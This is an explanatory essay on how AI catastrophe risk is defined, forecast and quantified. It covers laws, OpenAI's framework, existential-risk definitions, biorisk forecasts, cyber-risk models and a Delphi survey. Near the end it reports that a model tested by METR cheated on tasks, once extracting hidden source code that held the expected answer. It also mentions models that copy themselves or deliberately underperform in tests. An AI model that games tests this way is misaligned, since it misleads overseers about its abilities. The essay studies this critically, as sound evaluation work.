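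OpenAI's criteria can also exclude a severe danger because nobody knows how to measure it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a separate research category for several dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, including AI systems that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests. It also moves persuasion out of the framework and into the company's other policies, while the EU code names harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks.

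In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that risk categories reproduce prevailing ideas about whose interests matter most. Comparing the laws gives this some support. The EU Act sets out to protect a woman whom a biased hiring system keeps rejecting, but her lost career could never count as part of a catastrophe under California's law. That doesn't show that Californian lawmakers thought her unimportant, because they could protect her through other laws.

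### The case for a line

The policy group whose report led to SB 53 advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technology. In its analysis, the Assembly committee defends the three kinds of behaviour on this ground. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide them through making a new one. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms.

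A numerical threshold also gives developers some advance notice of what they must report on. If the law covered every harm a model might contribute to, a developer could bury a warning about biological weapons among hundreds of pages on minor errors. And after an incident, officials can usually count the casualties without arguing about values.

A numerical threshold for severity is less decisive before an incident, because a developer still has to judge whether a risk of 51 deaths is "foreseeable and material", and the laws give no probability threshold for that. One developer might report a danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while another might consider it too remote to mention. These definitions are severity-first in their own way, because they quantify how bad the harm must be but not how likely.

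These arguments support having a threshold, but not 50 in particular. The original RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more casualties, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025), and New York later adopted California's lower figure. California's technology department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it isn't required to review the number of casualties.

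Other thresholds in AI assessment have equally conventional origins. Under a common American test, a hiring tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, trace the figure to legal tradition and say that no evidence yet shows that it identifies unfairness better than 70 or 90 per cent.

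Whatever the threshold, an average alone doesn't show how often a tool will cross it. Suppose a tool's ratio averages 85 per cent across employers and follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the tool will fail the test at about 16 per cent of employers. If it is 10 points, the tool will fail at about 31 per cent. Wilson and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the fairness results they reviewed had no estimate of variability, so readers could not have made this calculation for those results.

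### Losing humanity's potential

SB 53 puts an incident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone. Philosophers use a narrower term, "existential risk", for the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an earlier version of its policy, treated existential risk as part of catastrophic risk.

Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions depend on a value judgment that they leave open, because nobody can tell whether an event has destroyed our potential without some idea of which futures would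 be worth having.

Ten billion people might live contentedly for a million years but never develop technology much beyond today's. Bostrom counts such permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe because humanity would never come close to what it could have achieved. Someone who values peace and stability more than growth might call the same future a triumph.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to such definitions in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" combines utilitarian ethics, hopes for radical technological progress and an overriding concern for the far future. Few people share this combination, so a small group's vision of a good future determines what counts as a catastrophe for everyone. They would separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical question of what would be lost, and give many more people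 a say in that question.

Ord can reply that he deliberately leaves the content of humanity's potential open, for people to work out together over a long period of reflection. And extinction would destroy that potential on almost any view of what it is. A researcher who studies how a pandemic could kill everyone can therefore call such a pandemic an existential risk without being a utilitarian or wanting to settle other planets.

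The reply works well for extinction by pandemic, but less well for some of the outcomes that people fear from AI. Suppose that AI systems replace human beings and build a flourishing civilization. Humans would be extinct, but intelligent life that originated on Earth would not, so under Bostrom's definition, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the AI civilization's future is desirable. Two forecasters could agree that this outcome has a 10 per cent chance and still disagree about whether to include it in the probability of an existential catastrophe.

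## What does a probability of AI catastrophe tell us?

A forecast of AI catastrophe is easiest to examine when it concerns an event anyone could recognize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of forecasts about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the probability of such an epidemic in 2028.

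The median expert put the probability at 0.3 per cent. The experts also estimated how it would change if AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026. For one of these, matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5 per cent. The generalists gave similar answers.

### From a percentage to a number of deaths

To calculate expected deaths, we also need to know how many people such an epidemic would kill, but the definition sets only a minimum. If every epidemic killed 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500, an increase of 1,200. If every epidemic killed 10 million, the increase would be 120,000 a year. Two people who accept both percentages can therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about how many expected deaths AI adds.

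The probabilities come from expert judgement, and, as with reactor meltdowns, the historical record is only a weak check on them. If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.3 per cent a year, there is an 86 per cent chance of going 50 years without one. At 1.5 per cent a year, that chance is still 47 per cent.

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5 per cent, because an expert who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have imagined that it would have many other dangerous abilities by then. She should raise her forecast by less if the test was just easier than it looked, but she might need to raise it by more if she had underestimated AI in general.

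### A second panel and a laboratory trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The event they were asked about was slightly broader, because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed at least 100,000 people. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although AI had by then passed the virology test. The first panel's median expert had predicted 1.5 per cent, five times as much, if AI passed. The two panels had different members, so the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason to be wary of the higher figure.

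The median also doesn't show how much the panellists disagreed. A quarter of the second panel gave a probability of 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, those two probabilities imply five and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

When opinions differ this much, the choice of average matters. Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent, but the mean is about 2.3 per cent, because the most worried forecaster's answer pulls it up. Reporting the median gives her answer no more influence than if she had said 1 per cent.

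The survey accompanied a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs. They had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that are important for building a virus. About five people in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) completed all three, compared with about four in the LLM group (5.2 per cent). The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent in the internet-only group and 27 per cent in the LLM group. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent.

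Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers narrowed. The forecasts therefore respond to evidence and are not mere expressions of anxiety. But the trial tested only what novices could do with the models of summer 2025. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved their forecasts towards the group's without learning anything new about epidemics.

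### How to build a quantitative model

Instead of asking experts for one overall probability, analysts can break a danger into steps, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple email fraud to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four quantities:

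Damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 50 gangs each attack 200 small businesses a year, that 5 per cent of the attacks succeed and that each success does $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. Now suppose that AI increases the number of gangs by 20 per cent, the attacks per gang by 50 per cent, the damage per success by 20 per cent and the success rate from 5 to 8 per cent. The expected damage is then about $173 million, roughly three and a half times as much, although no factor has doubled. Errors multiply in the same way. An expert whose estimates are twice too high for all four factors will get a total 16 times too high.

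The table shows what each step of the real models mainly depends on.

| Step | What Murray and colleagues did | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Picked nine that were realistic and common, and in which they expected AI to help attackers | Expert judgement, and a value choice about which dangers to study |
| Choose a severity measure | Counted only economic harm, in dollars | Value choice |
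| Describe the attack | Divided it into stages and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every one | Expert judgement |
| Estimate the risk without AI | Used crime statistics, case studies and an expert reviewer | Evidence, with expert judgement where data were thin |
| Measure what AI can do | Used scores on two sets of hacking tasks | Evidence, after a judgement about which tests were relevant |
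| Estimate how AI changes the risk | Asked nine cybersecurity experts about one scenario, and used an LLM to imitate experts for the others | Expert judgement |
| Combine the estimates | Ran many random simulations, giving each expert equal weight | Arithmetic, plus a judgement about the weights |

The sixth step matters most for estimating how much danger AI adds, and it has the least evidence behind it. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate.

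The imitation experts' probability estimates were, on average, within 6 per cent of the human experts' estimates. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the researchers ran both sets of answers through the whole model, the estimated increases in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet. They also acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm and deaths, but if an attack shut down a hospital and killed a patient, their measure would count only the financial cost.

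The price that a risk model puts on a death can be easy to miss. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It concludes that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly probability from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and $8 million per death. The paper's online summary instead gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion, or $12 million per death. The summary has fewer deaths but greater damage, so unless its total includes other losses, the two versions use different prices for a death.

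### What 272 experts ranked highest

A model of ransomware can't show whether ransomware matters more than, say, the spread of false information. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks on a common scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

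For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Twenty points for the catastrophic level meant a probability of 20 per cent. The experts did this once assuming that organizations and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

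These five risks had the highest average severity without further measures. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the panel's average.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
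| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

The average severity is a poor guide to how likely the worst outcomes are, because an expert who is certain of level 3 and one who assigns 50% to negligible and 50% to catastrophic both give an average of 3.

"Catastrophic" also covered very different events. A risk could reach the top level by causing more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy, among other outcomes. At the $12.8 million that EPA used for each avoided death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,800 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally bad. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.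 As a result, a $50 billion loss fits neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if no further measures are taken. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If the same disaster would count under all 18, the chance would be 10 per cent. The researchers did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. With practical measures in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

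Experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The narrow ranges in the table can hide this because they show uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. About 120 panellists claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated that risk, the range in the table implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, so many of their estimates must have been far from the average of 21.5 per cent. All the experts also listed the three risks that worried them most, and no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of the lists.

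The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members had volunteered, and they rated only risks they specialized in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They describe their own figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

### "Cannot rule out"

Companies sometimes classify a model as dangerous without giving a probability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capability in an upcoming model. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

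Someone who thought the chance of critical capability was 2 per cent could say this, and so could someone who thought it was 60 per cent. Whether both should take precautions depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A developer who wrongly treats a model as critical delays a useful product and may keep it from people who defend computer networks. A developer who wrongly treats it as harmless may give attackers a weapon. If the second mistake is 99 times as bad as the first, the threshold for acting is 1 per cent, by the earlier calculation of inductive risk, and both people should act. If the mistakes are equally bad, only the person whose estimate is 60 per cent should act.

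A developer can therefore have good reason to apply the stricter safeguards to a model it thinks is probably not critical. Readers who take the classification as a finding about the model will overestimate what the developer knows.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, phrased a similar judgement the other way round in June, saying it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, met the critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The two judgements concerned different models and capabilities, but both phrasings can be true of the same model. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a model meets the critical threshold, a tester can truthfully say that she doesn't believe it does and that she can't rule it out.

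### When a model cheats

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was hard to measure because the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
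|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model behaves the same way in every row. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 100 hours. It completes two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the tester excludes the tasks it cheated on, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon reaches 100 hours only under the last method.

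Each method suits a different question. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, since a stolen answer is no use to it. Someone worried about hacking might be more interested in the cheating, because finding a hidden file takes skill, though that skill doesn't show that the model could have done the 100 hours of work. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

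METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR chose its standard method before seeing the results, so nobody could suspect it of picking a convenient number. But if a regulator set a limit of 50 hours, how the rule treated cheating would determine whether this model exceeded it.

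### Should anyone publish such numbers?

Critics think that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and the forecasters' record partly supports them. AI's results on the virology test came years earlier than they expected, but in the laboratory, the median forecaster expected five times as many novices to succeed with LLMs as actually did. Because these errors went in opposite directions, we can't correct the forecasts by moving them all up or down. A figure such as 21.5 per cent also looks much more precise than the opinions behind it.

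Supporters reply that officials and companies have to make the same judgements anyway. A company that calls its safeguards adequate has already judged that the remaining harm is unlikely enough, or mild enough, to accept. Unless it gives figures, nobody can tell which it meant. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a vague prediction is hard to prove wrong. A prediction that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten would be hard to defend if the damage stayed level, whereas people could argue for years about whether damage had risen "significantly". Publishing each step of a risk model also lets experts find out where they disagree, which might be about the number of attackers but not their skill.

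Numbers can be useful for comparing policies even when their absolute level is doubtful. In the 2025 biology study, the experts' median estimate of the probability of an epidemic was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round their restrictions, and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. If the experts exaggerated both figures by a factor of ten, the two measures together would still cut the risk by about two-thirds.

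But a government paying for safeguards needs to know the absolute probabilities too. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the experts' figures imply that these safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, worth about $11 billion at EPA's price. If both probabilities are ten times too high, the benefit is about $1.1 billion. The benefit of a programme that cost $5 billion a year would exceed its cost only in the first case.

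This is a good argument for publishing the whole range of estimates and testing whether a decision changes across that range, but not for withholding the estimates, because the government would still have to decide whether to spend the $5 billion.

### Five questions about a figure

A reader who comes across a probability of AI catastrophe can ask:

- What event does it describe? An estimate for epidemics started by lone attackers leaves out laboratory accidents and attacks by governments.
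- Which population does it cover? This means both the people who might be harmed and the AI systems that might harm them. A probability for all the AI in the world doesn't show how much danger one company's next model would add.
- Over what period? The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent over five years is equivalent to about 4.7 per cent a year, if the risk is the same every year.
- What severity scale does it use? Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, far below their own panel's. One reason is that a catastrophe there could mean 800 million deaths instead of one million.
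- What evidence is behind it, and who controlled that evidence? METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
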